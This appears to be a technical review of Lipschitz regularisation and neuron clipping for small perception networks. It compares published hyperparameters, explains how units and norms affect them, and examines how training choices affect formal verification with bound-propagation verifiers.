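No published study appears to compare small perception networks trained with a Lipschitz penalty, with neuron clipping, and with both. Two studies come close, but Huang and colleagues did not test clipping separately from their Lipschitz bound, and Klachko and colleagues used a gradient penalty to address errors in the weights, not in the input. Published settings for the two measures therefore come mostly from separate studies with different units, norms and aims.

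Two papers report systematic sweeps. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, varied the three settings of a Lipschitz penalty for image classifiers. Jia and Xiao (2026), in *Activation-Flexible ANN-to-SNN Conversion with Finite-State Markov Neurons*, varied the ceiling on a trained network's neurons, for a purpose unrelated to robustness. The table compares their settings with those of CLIP and of Huang and colleagues' clipped networks. A dash means the setting does not apply or the study does not report it. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

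| Setting | Bungert and colleagues (CLIP) | Khan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Jia and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | MNIST: 2 × 64 sigmoid neurons; Fashion-MNIST: small convolutional | 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 7 to 10 layers | MNIST: 256 and 128 ReLUs |
| Penalty weight λ | Final values 0.01 to 9.82 | 10 | Worst-case loss: 0 rising to 1 (with BCP); hinge loss: 0 or 0.01 | – |
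| Target L | – | 0.032 | – | – |
| Sampling radius σ | – | 0.1 (MNIST), 0.03 (colour images) | – | – |
| Threshold θ | – | – | Learned for each neuron | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or none |
| Warm-up | λ changes throughout training | – | Perturbation size grows over 125 to 400 epochs | – |
| Norm | l2 | l2 | l2 | – |
| Input scaling | – | 0 to 1; colour channels then normalised | Radii refer to pixels from 0 to 1 | – |
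| Basis for the choice | Training accuracy of 95, 90 or 85% | Sweeps on held-out training images | Test radius; sweep of the hinge weight | Fewest spikes for a given accuracy gap |

### A target of 0.032 and a weight of 10

Khan and colleagues trained convolutional networks to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate classifier then labels. The embedding has 16 numbers for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette-160, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. One of their classifiers stores a prototype for each class and picks the class whose prototype is nearest.

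Suppose an image's embedding is 0.14 from the nearest prototype and 0.30 from the nearest prototype of another class. The label cannot change unless the embedding moves at least half the difference, 0.08. If the embedding network has a Lipschitz constant of 0.032, any change to the image smaller than 0.08/0.032 = 2.5 leaves the label the same. Lowering the Lipschitz constant also pulls the embeddings closer together, so this radius does not grow in proportion.

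To push the network φ towards a target L, training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each image x. This gives a neighbour x′, and the penalty is

the sum over all images of max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² − L²·‖x′ − x‖²)

Pairs that respect the target add nothing to the penalty, and the task loss is cross-entropy. Khan and colleagues tried nine targets between 0 and 1. With a target of 0.707 or more, the penalty almost vanished because ordinary training already kept the sampled pairs within the limit. With a target of 0.032 (the square root of 0.001), the loss curves nearly coincided with those for a target of zero, which penalises every movement of the embedding. They chose 0.032 because it was the smallest value they could still distinguish from zero. It is therefore at the strict end of the useful range, and the trained networks are not known to have it as their Lipschitz constant.

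The experiments used six values of λ with the target fixed at 0.032. A violation is a sampled pair that exceeds the target. All figures are percentages.

| λ | MNIST: violations | MNIST: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: violations | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Imagenette: violations | Imagenette: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 98.3 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
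| 10 | 25.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 | 75.5 | 55.1 | 66.5 |
| 20 | 14.7 | 98.1 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 33.4 | 56.1 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 98.2 | 59.0 | 70.2 | 18.9 | 40.1 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 98.1 | 40.1 | 67.0 | 13.1 | 30.7 |

On MNIST, increasing λ had almost no effect on accuracy. On Imagenette, increasing it from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, though part of that drop may be due to incomplete training, since all networks trained for 50 epochs and the penalised ones converged more slowly. At the chosen λ of 10, nearly all CIFAR-10 pairs still exceeded the limit, and the average ratio of embedding change to image change was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target.

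L may exceed the target even on MNIST, where the average ratio of 0.028 is below it. The network has 784 inputs and 16 outputs, so where it is roughly linear it responds to at most 16 independent directions of change. Noise spreads evenly over all 784 dimensions, and on average only 16/784 of its squared length falls in those directions. The average ratio can therefore be at most √(16/784), one seventh, of the steepest slope. If the network is roughly linear over the sampled distances, an average of 0.028 implies slopes of about 0.2 or more near some images, at least six times the target. Khan and colleagues treat their robustness results as empirical and ran no verifier.

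They recommend a noise level σ of the same order as the largest attack, but the values they used were smaller. They set σ to 0.1 on MNIST, where the largest attack changed each pixel by 0.4, and to 0.03 on the colour images, where it changed each pixel by 0.067. These were the smallest values at which the penalty stayed clearly active. On the colour images, raising σ from 0.03 to 0.5 reduced the remaining penalty about tenfold, but this does not mean the networks became smoother. The permitted movement keeps growing with the distance to the neighbour, while the embedding's actual movement levels off, so distant pairs satisfy the limit more easily.

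Khan and colleagues report loss curves for the different values of L and σ, but clean accuracy only for the different values of λ and for the final settings. They write that accuracy stays within one percentage point of the baseline across the active range of L, but their results at L = 0.032 show larger drops on colour images. With an ordinary linear classifier on top, the penalty raised MNIST accuracy from 98.2% to 98.4%, but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.0% to 76.3% and Imagenette accuracy from 73.2% to 65.2%.

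The gain in robustness also varied. On MNIST, when an attack could change every pixel by 0.2, the penalised network with prototypes kept about 53% accuracy, while every unpenalised network fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change needed an average l2 change of 0.194 both with and without the penalty. Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier mattered more than the Lipschitz loss.

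### Penalty weights in other studies

The final values of λ in CLIP, which adjusts the weight towards a chosen training accuracy, show how widely it can range within one study:

| Target training accuracy | Final λ, MNIST | Final λ, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 3.91 | 0.74 |
| 85% | 9.82 | 4.18 |

λ was five times larger on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST for the 90% target, but 18 times smaller for the 95% target. The networks also differed between the two data sets, so the images alone may not explain the differences in λ.

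The final Lipschitz bound and the accuracy also depend on the norm. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, penalised a Lipschitz bound for text classifiers, measuring input changes by the number of character edits. With λ = 0.01, the bound ended at 1.4 with 60% clean accuracy when the layers used the l∞ norm, 6.9 with 80% for l1, and 8.8 with 82% for l2.

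Their results also show that choosing λ by verified accuracy alone can select a nearly constant network. At λ = 0.1 with l∞, verified accuracy was 55.7%, by far the highest in that comparison for this norm. But clean accuracy was only 56.2%, barely above the 55.7% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. The penalty had made the network robust by making its output almost independent of the input.

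In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) set a limit on the Lipschitz constant instead of choosing a penalty weight. They describe their hyperparameters as intuitive to tune, but they too found that the choice of norm affects the resulting model.

### Clipping thresholds

Jia and Xiao wanted to convert ordinary networks into spiking ones, whose neurons communicate by discrete pulses. Large activations need many pulses, so capping them can reduce the number of pulses. They trained a ReLU network on MNIST, then applied each ceiling without retraining. For each ceiling, they looked for the spiking version with the fewest pulses whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the clipped ReLU network's.

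| Ceiling | Spike transmissions per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | No version met the criterion |
| 2 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 9,100 |
| 6 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 11,100 |
| None | 13,000 |

A ceiling of 4 reduced the traffic by 30%. At a ceiling of 1, about 80% of the active neurons in the first hidden layer and 39% in the second exceeded the limit, so a ceiling this low clips ordinary activations as well as the rare large ones.

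Jia and Xiao did not measure robustness. They counted spike transmissions as a rough indicator of resource use and warn against reading the counts as physical energy. They compared each spiking network with an original network that had the same ceiling, so the table does not show how much accuracy was lost through clipping itself. It supports only the conclusion that moderate ceilings preserved accuracy during conversion and a ceiling of 1 did not.

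In a larger convolutional network, a ceiling of 6 reduced spike transmissions by 27% on MNIST. But on the harder images of CIFAR-10, Jia and Xiao set the ceiling at the 95th percentile of the pre-activations, and the clipped network needed 29% more transmissions than the unclipped one. They suggest that the largest activations may carry useful information there, but say only a comparison with retrained networks could establish this.

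The thresholds can also be learned during training, as in the networks of Huang and colleagues and of Klachko and colleagues. On TinyImageNet, Huang and colleagues gave their hinge loss a weight of 0.01 and multiplied its saturation term by a further 0.1, so that term had an effective weight of 0.001.

### Warm-up schedules

Huang and colleagues gradually increased the perturbation size from zero over 150 of 300 epochs on MNIST, 400 of 800 on CIFAR-10 and 125 of 250 on TinyImageNet. With BCP, the weight on the worst-case loss rose from 0 to 1 over the same period. CIFAR-10 training also had 20 warm-up epochs. A gradual start makes sense because an untrained network has small margins, and the easiest way to reduce a full-strength worst-case loss may be to make every output the same.

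The final perturbation size in training was 0.155 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on TinyImageNet. Both were larger than the 0.141 used for testing, because training at a slightly larger size tends to improve certification. On MNIST, the training and testing sizes were both 1.58.

Khan and colleagues report no warm-up, but on MNIST their penalty rose for the first five to ten epochs and then declined. The embeddings start close together, so few pairs exceed the limit until the network begins to separate the classes. A penalty with a fixed weight can therefore start small without a schedule.

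Other studies start from a trained network. In their curve-fitting experiment, Bungert and colleagues first trained without a penalty, then with λ = 10, 1 and 10⁻¹⁰, starting each time from the previous result. They consider this gradual reduction necessary to find the smoothest network that fits the data. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) take a trained network with one hidden layer and keep its output weights and its on–off patterns on the training data fixed. The remaining problem is convex, and its solution never has a higher regularised training loss than the starting network. This guarantee does not extend to accuracy on new inputs.

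### Why the values do not transfer

A Lipschitz constant L is measured in output change per unit of input change. If a program stores pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every input change becomes 255 times larger while the output stays the same, so L is divided by 255. A target L of 0.032 becomes 0.000125, and noise of 0.1 becomes 25.5.

The right λ depends on how the penalty and the task loss respond to such changes. Yin and Lesage-Landry, for example, penalise the square of a Lipschitz bound and add up the squared errors over all training examples. CLIP penalises an estimate of L itself and averages the task loss. The same λ has a very different effect in the two. The following conversions keep the balance between the two parts of the loss when the network computes the same function in other units:

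| Change | L | λ, penalty on L | λ, penalty on L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 | ÷ 255 | × 255 | × 65,025 |
| Position from metres to centimetres, with squared error | × 100 | × 100 | Unchanged |
| Task loss summed over n images instead of averaged | Unchanged | × n | × n |

With Khan and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, λ stays the same if L and σ change with the pixel scale as described, because neither of the penalty's terms changes. Batch size may still matter, because their formula sums the penalty over the images. If a program sums the penalty over each batch but averages the cross-entropy, as many programs do by default, λ = 10 acts four times as strongly with CIFAR-10's batches of 128 as with MNIST's batches of 32.

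Normalisation also changes the units. Many programs subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a constant of 0.032 per normalised unit is 0.128 per unit on the 0–1 pixel scale. A certificate that used 0.032 on the pixel scale would overstate the radius fourfold.

How strict a target is also depends on what the method measures. The value 0.032 applies to random pairs and to an embedding, not to the final scores. The same number would be far stricter as a limit on the product bound of a whole classifier.

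The product bound also depends on how the hidden neurons are scaled. Kuang and colleagues lowered the bound of a trained MNIST network with 100 ReLUs per layer from 26.78 to 21.94 by rescaling its hidden neurons. They also proved that rescaling in the other direction can make the bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

Thresholds depend on the same scaling. In the two-neuron example with both ceilings at 1.5, doubling the second neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight preserves the function only if that neuron's ceiling also doubles, to 3. If it stays at 1.5, the network becomes

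y = min(max(2·x₁, 0), 1.5) + min(max(2·x₂, 0), 1.5) − 3

The largest possible output is now 1.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 0, so the network can never detect an obstacle. A threshold such as 4 or 6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of the pre-activations. The share of neurons that the threshold saturates is easier to compare between networks.

### Choosing values for a new network

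These dependencies suggest measuring the new network before choosing any values. The starting points below are rules of thumb, and no study has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Fix the input units, the norm and the size ε of the disturbance that matters. Include any normalisation in the units.
2. Train the network without either measure. Record its clean accuracy, task loss and Lipschitz bound, and the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the positive pre-activations in each layer.
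3. For a position estimator, derive the target from the tolerance δ, as L = δ/ε. Then check the training data for pairs of images whose correct positions differ by more than L times the distance between the images. No network that meets the target can be exactly right on both. For a classifier, leave the target open, because its scores have no fixed scale.
4. Start with a λ at which the penalty is about a tenth of the task loss. With a task loss of 0.3 and a bound of 30, that is 0.001. Raise and lower λ in steps of about a factor of three. Alternatively, let the program adjust λ towards a chosen training accuracy, as in CLIP, or towards a chosen bound, as Kuang and colleagues do.
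5. Measure the pre-activations again, because the penalty will have changed their scale. Try ceilings at the 99th, 95th and 90th percentiles of each layer, continue training, and record how many neurons saturate.
6. Repeat a short sweep of λ with the ceiling in place. Train versions with neither measure, with each one alone and with both, using several random seeds.

If the penalty uses neighbours made by adding noise to the input, the noise's standard deviation σ needs its own sweep. Noise on n pixel values has a typical l2 length of σ·√n, so σ = 0.1 gives a length of 2.8 on a 28×28 greyscale image but 11 on a 64×64 colour image. A σ that suits one image size may therefore place neighbours much too far away, or too close, on another.

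Settings should be chosen by their verified accuracy on validation images, with a minimum clean accuracy to rule out nearly constant networks. The test images should be kept for the final result. When networks are compared under attack, the attack should target only the classification loss. In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the attack's loss, which made their networks appear much more robust than they were.

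## Whether the trained networks are easier to verify

A verifier can decide cases that a Lipschitz certificate cannot, but its search may take minutes per image or never finish. Lipschitz regularisation and neuron clipping can shorten this search if they narrow the neurons' ranges or leave fewer neurons unstable. Neither technique guarantees a shorter search, and the experiments that come closest to testing for one changed several things at once.

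### How a verifier bounds the output

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the verifier's task as proving that a function F(x) is positive for every x in a region. For a classifier, F is the correct class's score minus another class's score, and each of the other classes requires its own proof. For a position estimator, F can be the tolerance δ minus the change in the estimate. The verifier computes a lower bound on F, and if this bound is positive, the proof is complete.

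The cheapest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation. It gives every neuron a range, computed from the ranges of the neurons before it as if those could vary independently. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1)

shows what this loses. For x between −2 and 2, the true output lies between 0 and 2. The two pre-activations range from −1 to 3 and from −3 to 1, so the two ReLUs put out values between 0 and 3 and between 0 and 1. Subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 3. The lower end is wrong by 1 because it combines the smallest value of one neuron with the largest value of the other, and no single x produces both.

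Linear bound propagation avoids part of this error. It carries each bound through the network as a linear expression in the inputs, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. A stable neuron fits into such an expression exactly. For an unstable ReLU whose pre-activation z ranges from l to u, the method uses two straight lines that enclose the function:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, and the verifier α-CROWN tunes it for each neuron by gradient steps. To bound f from below, the method needs the lower line for the neuron that f adds and the upper line for the neuron that f subtracts. This gives

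f(x) ≥ α·(x + 1) − (x + 2)/4

With α = ¼, x cancels and the bound is −0.25, which is much closer to the true minimum of 0 than the interval bound of −1 is.

### Branching on unstable neurons

The bound of −0.25 is too low to prove that f stays above −0.1, so a branch-and-bound verifier would split an unstable neuron into its on and off cases.

A single split, on whether the neuron ReLU(x + 1) is on or off, proves the property. If it is off, x is at most −1. The other neuron's pre-activation is then at most −2, so that neuron is also off and f is exactly 0. If ReLU(x + 1) is on, x is at least −1 and the other neuron's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 1. The upper line for that neuron becomes (x + 1)/3, so f is at least ⅔·(x + 1), which is never negative.

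The proof works only because the verifier recomputed the other neuron's range after the split. With the old range of −3 to 1, the bound in both cases would still be −0.25, and the verifier would have to split the other neuron as well. Most programs keep the old ranges because recomputing them in every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that for a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per case, while its own faster update takes 0.3 seconds. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, its most thorough version reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. These gains come from a better verifier, so they don't depend on how a network was trained.

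A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. This suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-regions at once on a graphics processor. Input splitting is infeasible for most images. Halving the range of each of the 128 pixels in Julian and colleagues' taxiing network once would produce about 10³⁸ sub-regions.

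### Counting the cases with clipped neurons

*Clip-and-Verify* gives a worst case of K^U combinations for any exact verifier that distinguishes the linear pieces of each neuron, where U is the number of unstable neurons and K is the number of pieces each can be on. A ReLU has two pieces, so making ten ReLUs stable divides the worst case by 1,024. A clipped ReLU has three (off, linear and saturated), so clipping lowers the worst case only if it makes enough neurons stable to offset the extra piece. In a network with 32 unstable ReLUs, for example, the worst case is 4.3 billion combinations, and clipping lowers it only if at most 20 neurons remain unstable, since 3²⁰ is 3.5 billion and 3²¹ is 10.5 billion.

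In practice the comparison is less unfavourable to clipping, because a clipped neuron whose range crosses only one of its kinks can be on only two of its three linear pieces. The two-neuron example, y = ReLU(2·x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 3, shows how clipping at 1.5 can help or hurt. Both cases start from the input (1, 1) and let each reading change by the same amount.

| Change per reading | Network | First pre-activation | State of first neuron | Output range |
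|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ordinary ReLU | 1.8 to 2.2 | Always on | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 0.1 | Clipped at 1.5 | 1.8 to 2.2 | Always saturated | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.3 | Ordinary ReLU | 1.4 to 2.6 | Always on | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| 0.3 | Clipped at 1.5 | 1.4 to 2.6 | Linear or saturated | −0.2 to 1.1 |

For changes up to 0.1, no neuron is unstable in either network, and clipping halves the width of the output range. But the lower end falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the narrower range does not mean a larger safety margin. For changes up to 0.3, the first neuron's range crosses the clipping ceiling, which makes the neuron unstable in the clipped network but not in the ordinary ReLU network. The second neuron is stable throughout. Neither network is robust at 0.3, so the extra case adds work but does not change the result.

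With fixed weights, clipping cannot reduce the number of unstable neurons in the first hidden layer. The pre-activations there depend only on the input and the weights, so clipping does not change their ranges, but it adds a kink to the activation function that those ranges may cross. Any reduction must come from later layers, which receive narrower ranges, or from training that changes the weights.

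Suppose the example's output y feeds another neuron, ReLU(y − 1), and each reading can change by 0.1. In the ordinary network, this neuron's pre-activation ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the neuron is unstable. In the clipped network, the range is −0.7 to −0.3, so the neuron is always off. If the neuron is ReLU(y − 0.5) instead, it is stable in the ordinary network, where the range is 0.1 to 0.9, but unstable in the clipped network, where the range is −0.2 to 0.2. This can happen because clipping shifts the range as well as narrowing it, and the shifted range can include the ReLU's kink at zero.

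The verifier's treatment of clipping matters too. Any clipped ReLU equals a difference of two ordinary ones:

min(max(z, 0), θ) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − θ)

The function f above is a clipped ReLU with z = x + 1 and θ = 2. A program that supports only ordinary ReLUs can use this identity, but its linear lower bound may then fall to −0.25 for a neuron whose output is never negative. Straight lines fitted directly to the clipped function would give the correct lower bound of 0 without any split.

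### Why a smaller Lipschitz constant may not help

A smaller Lipschitz constant L does not by itself make neurons stable. Shrinking only the last layer's weights and biases lowers L but does not change any hidden neuron's range, so a verifier has to check the same cases.

Scaling down the incoming weights and biases of a ReLU layer does not help either, because it shrinks each pre-activation's range and its distance from zero by the same factor. For a first-layer neuron with weight vector w and pre-activation z, no input change of l2 length up to r can switch the neuron if |z| is larger than ‖w‖·r. The neuron's stability therefore depends on the ratio |z|/‖w‖, which is the distance from the input to the surface where the neuron switches.

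A Lipschitz penalty can increase this ratio indirectly. The pre-activation is w·x + b, and the product bound ignores the bias b. If training shrinks w and leaves b unchanged, the neuron's switching surface moves further from typical images, and more neurons stay in one state. Whether this happens depends on the data, the initial weights and the rest of the loss.

If neurons are clipped at a fixed ceiling, fewer pre-activations reach it when a penalty shrinks all the weights. The network may then behave like an ordinary ReLU network, without the flat regions and extra kinks that clipping adds.

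### Penalising negative weights

Lin, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *T4V*, trained networks for verifiers that rely on interval analysis. They observe that weights with mixed signs make intervals grow. In one of their examples, two inputs each vary by ±0.01. One neuron adds them, another computes three times their sum, and the output is 5 times the first neuron minus 3 times the second. The true output is therefore −4 times the sum of the inputs and stays within ±0.08. Interval analysis gives ±0.28 because it does not account for the two terms partly cancelling.

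This error disappears if all the weights in each layer have the same sign. Lin and colleagues prove this for sequences of weight matrices. The argument extends to ReLUs when the weights are non-negative, because raising an input never lowers any neuron's output, so the lowest inputs give the lowest output and the highest inputs give the highest. The two-neuron example has no negative weights, so its interval ranges in the table above are exact. In a classifier, though, the correct class's lead is one score minus another, and this subtraction introduces negative weights at the last step.

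Forcing every weight to be positive could make a network much less accurate, so Lin and colleagues use a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) · task loss + λ · penalty

penalty = 0.9·‖W⁻‖ + 0.1·‖W⁺‖, summed over the layers

W⁻ contains only the negative weights of a layer and W⁺ only the positive ones. The norm is the Frobenius norm. After training, nearly all the negative weights were close to zero.

The MNIST networks had two layers of 50 neurons, two of 200, or five of 200. The verifier, Fast-and-Complete, combines bound propagation with linear programming and branching. It ran on the correctly classified images among 200 random test images, with a timeout of 60 seconds per image. Depending on the network, every pixel could change by 20, 15 or 8 grey levels out of 255. As λ rose from zero, the verifier finished in time on a larger share of images for every network, reaching about 90% for the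 two-layer ones. Small values of λ produced much of this increase with a minor loss of accuracy, while larger values reduced accuracy more, particularly in the five-layer network.

A convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with about 17,500 neurons in its two convolutional layers, showed the same pattern, but the results varied more between the three training runs. For this network, the pixels could change by 3 grey levels and the timeout was 120 seconds.

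Lin and colleagues count an image as verified if the verifier finishes, whether it proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so these shares are not verified accuracies. A fragile network could score well on this measure because counterexamples are quick to find. The team therefore also attacked 1,000 images and found that the penalty generally made networks trained for accuracy alone more robust, so quick counterexamples probably do not explain the gain for those networks. When the MNIST networks were already trained with a robustness loss, the penalty made them somewhat less robust, and counterexamples may account for part of the increase.

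The experiment does not isolate the effect of Lipschitz regularisation, because the penalty changes both the signs and the size of the weights, and smaller Frobenius norms lower the upper limit on the product bound. A version with equal factors for negative and positive weights would help to separate the two effects, but Lin and colleagues do not report one. They also propose, but did not test, a Lipschitz version for a different kind of verifier, which samples a network's outputs and fits a polynomial to them. Such a verifier needs fewer samples for the same guarantee when L is smaller.

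### Training neurons to keep their state

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, aim at unstable neurons directly. Their training rewards the network when its neurons keep the same on–off state across a neighbourhood of each image. An exact count of state changes has no useful gradient, so they use a smooth substitute:

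1. Starting from a random neighbour of the image within ε, take gradient steps towards the neighbour with the lowest consistency score.
2. In each hidden layer, compute the cosine similarity between the pre-activations for the image and for the neighbour. This is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional.
3. Add up the similarities, giving more weight to layers with fewer neurons, and subtract a measure of how much the output probabilities differ.
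4. Subtract a multiple of this score from the classification loss.

Cosine similarity is an imperfect substitute for neuron stability because large pre-activations dominate the score, while the neurons most likely to be unstable are those with pre-activations near zero. For example, if a layer's pre-activations change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the second neuron switches off, but the cosine similarity is still 0.9998.

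Liu and colleagues compared their method with two forms of adversarial training, TRADES and Madry, and with ReLU Stable, an earlier loss that pushes both ends of a neuron's range to the same side of zero. They trained all the MNIST networks with ε = 0.3 and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 120 seconds for each of 1,000 test images. Networks M1 and M2 have about 0.16 and 0.17 million parameters, and M3 has 1.9 million. Each entry gives the percentage of images proved robust, followed by the average percentage of stable neurons.

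| Network and pixel change | TRADES | Madry | ReLU Stable | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, 0.2 | 89.5 / 34.8 | 86.7 / 65.7 | 79.0 / 25.2 | 92.2 / 64.5 |
| M1, 0.3 | 29.4 / 6.2 | 35.5 / 40.7 | 7.0 / 2.4 | 60.1 / 47.8 |
| M2, 0.2 | 85.6 / 27.7 | 71.3 / 66.1 | 71.8 / 20.5 | 91.8 / 68.0 |
| M2, 0.3 | 13.3 / 2.9 | 8.2 / 37.2 | 3.9 / 1.4 | 47.4 / 53.9 |
| M3, 0.1 | 94.5 / 78.4 | 87.8 / 69.3 | 86.0 / 48.4 | 96.6 / 92.1 |
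| M3, 0.2 | 2.3 / 17.2 | 0.2 / 10.0 | 1.5 / 4.3 | 46.3 / 68.7 |
| M3, 0.3 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 52.5 |

Training with the consistency loss produced the most proofs in every row where any method had a proof. The networks trained this way had a clean accuracy of 98.8 to 99.0%, within 0.4 percentage points of the best competing method. They were also faster to verify. On M1 with pixel changes of 0.2, verification took 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 12.8 to 28 seconds for the other methods.

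The share of stable neurons is nevertheless a poor predictor of the number of proofs. In M2 at 0.3, the Madry network had 37.2% stable neurons and 8.2% of images proved robust, while the TRADES network had 2.9% stable neurons and 13.3% proved. This is partly because the TRADES network resisted attacks better, and a verifier cannot prove an image robust if an attack succeeds on it. In M3 at 0.3, over half the neurons were stable, but α,β-CROWN proved no images robust. The worst case depends on the number of unstable neurons, and a network of 10,000 neurons with 52.5% stable would still have 4,750 unstable ones.

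Combining two of the methods often worked better than either alone. With 200 epochs of ReLU Stable and 200 epochs of both losses together, the proved share at 0.3 was about 79% for M1 and M2, and 39% for M3. Clean accuracy was 3.5, 2.8 and 0.5 percentage points lower, respectively, than with ReLU Stable alone. But adding the consistency loss to Madry training on M2 lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points and the proved share at 0.1 by 11.2 points.

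On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tuned each method until the clean accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. Pixels could change by up to 2 grey levels, and the verifier had 180 seconds for each of 200 images. The consistency loss again led to the most proofs, and up to 80.1% of the neurons in the largest network were stable. Matching the accuracies rules out the simplest explanation for easier verification, that the network has lost accuracy.

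The study's comparison includes neither a Lipschitz penalty nor clipping. The consistency loss only partly resembles a Lipschitz penalty. Its term for the output probabilities discourages steepness near the training images, much as a penalty on sampled slopes does. The cosine terms don't limit steepness directly, since doubling all of a layer's pre-activations leaves them unchanged. The study therefore supports training for stable neurons but provides little evidence on whether a smaller L would have the same effect.

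### Verifying 1-Lipschitz networks on l2 balls

Of these experiments, only the one in *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses explicitly Lipschitz-regularised networks. The paper is mainly about a weakness of linear bound propagation for changes measured in l2. This technique fits its straight lines over a box, so it encloses the l2 ball in the smallest possible box. With n inputs, the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the bounds can be too loose by up to that factor.

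The function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) shows the effect. On the l2 ball of radius 1 around zero, its minimum is −√2, or −1.41. Fitting over the enclosing box gives the lower line

−0.5·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ − 1

whose minimum over the ball is −1.71. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and recomputes the offset for the ball itself, which changes −1 to −0.71. The bound is then −1.41, the exact value. For a ball centred on zero, the box method's offset grows with the sum of the absolute slopes, while SDP-CROWN's grows with their l2 length. The method derives its offset from a semidefinite program but needs only one extra parameter per layer, so it can run on networks that are far too large for ordinary semidefinite programming.

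Chiu and colleagues tested nine ReLU networks. They trained each design normally, then trained a new network from scratch to reproduce the first one's outputs, adding the new network's spectral norm to the loss so that it would be 1-Lipschitz. Each verifier ran on the first 200 test images, and those that use branch and bound had 300 seconds per image. Percentages in the table are shares of images, and "attack" is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

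| Network | l2 radius | Clean | Attack | SDP-CROWN | Best branch and bound | α-CROWN | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 100 neurons | 1.0 | 79 | 54 | 32.5 | 41 | 1.5 | 29 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 89.5 | 84 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 62 | 55.5 | 49 | 20 | 7.5 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 66 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 3 | 0 | 33 |
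| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 51 | 47 | 42.5 | 36 | 24.5 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 60.5 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 18 | 6 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 53 | 50.5 | 46 | 31.5 | 22.5 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 74 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

The figures under "Clean" come from a column that the paper labels "Accuracy" without defining it. They are all multiples of 0.5% and higher than the accuracy under attack, which is consistent with clean accuracy on the same 200 images. If so, the Lipschitz limit lowered clean accuracy substantially. The fully connected MNIST network classified 79% of the images correctly, while Lin and colleagues' even smaller network, with two layers of 50 neurons and no penalty, reached 95.6% with ordinary training.

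On eight of the nine networks, the product bound verified more images than any of the standard branch-and-bound verifiers. It took at most 1.2 seconds for a whole network, while they often used most of their 300 seconds on each image. The comparison favours the product bound because the networks were trained to keep it small. LipSDP, the tighter semidefinite bound on L, raised the share of images verified by at most two percentage points wherever it finished. The product bound therefore probably falls short of the attack limit mainly because a single constant for the whole input space is too pessimistic around most images, as in Kuang and colleagues' experiments, rather than because its bound on L is loose.

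The exception is the network with 200 hidden neurons, which is the closest to a small perception network. BM-Full, a full semidefinite verifier, verified 53% of the images, almost the attack limit of 54%, but took about 20 minutes per image. Branch and bound verified 41%. The Lipschitz certificate from the product bound verified 29%, missing nearly half of the images that the slower BM-Full could verify.

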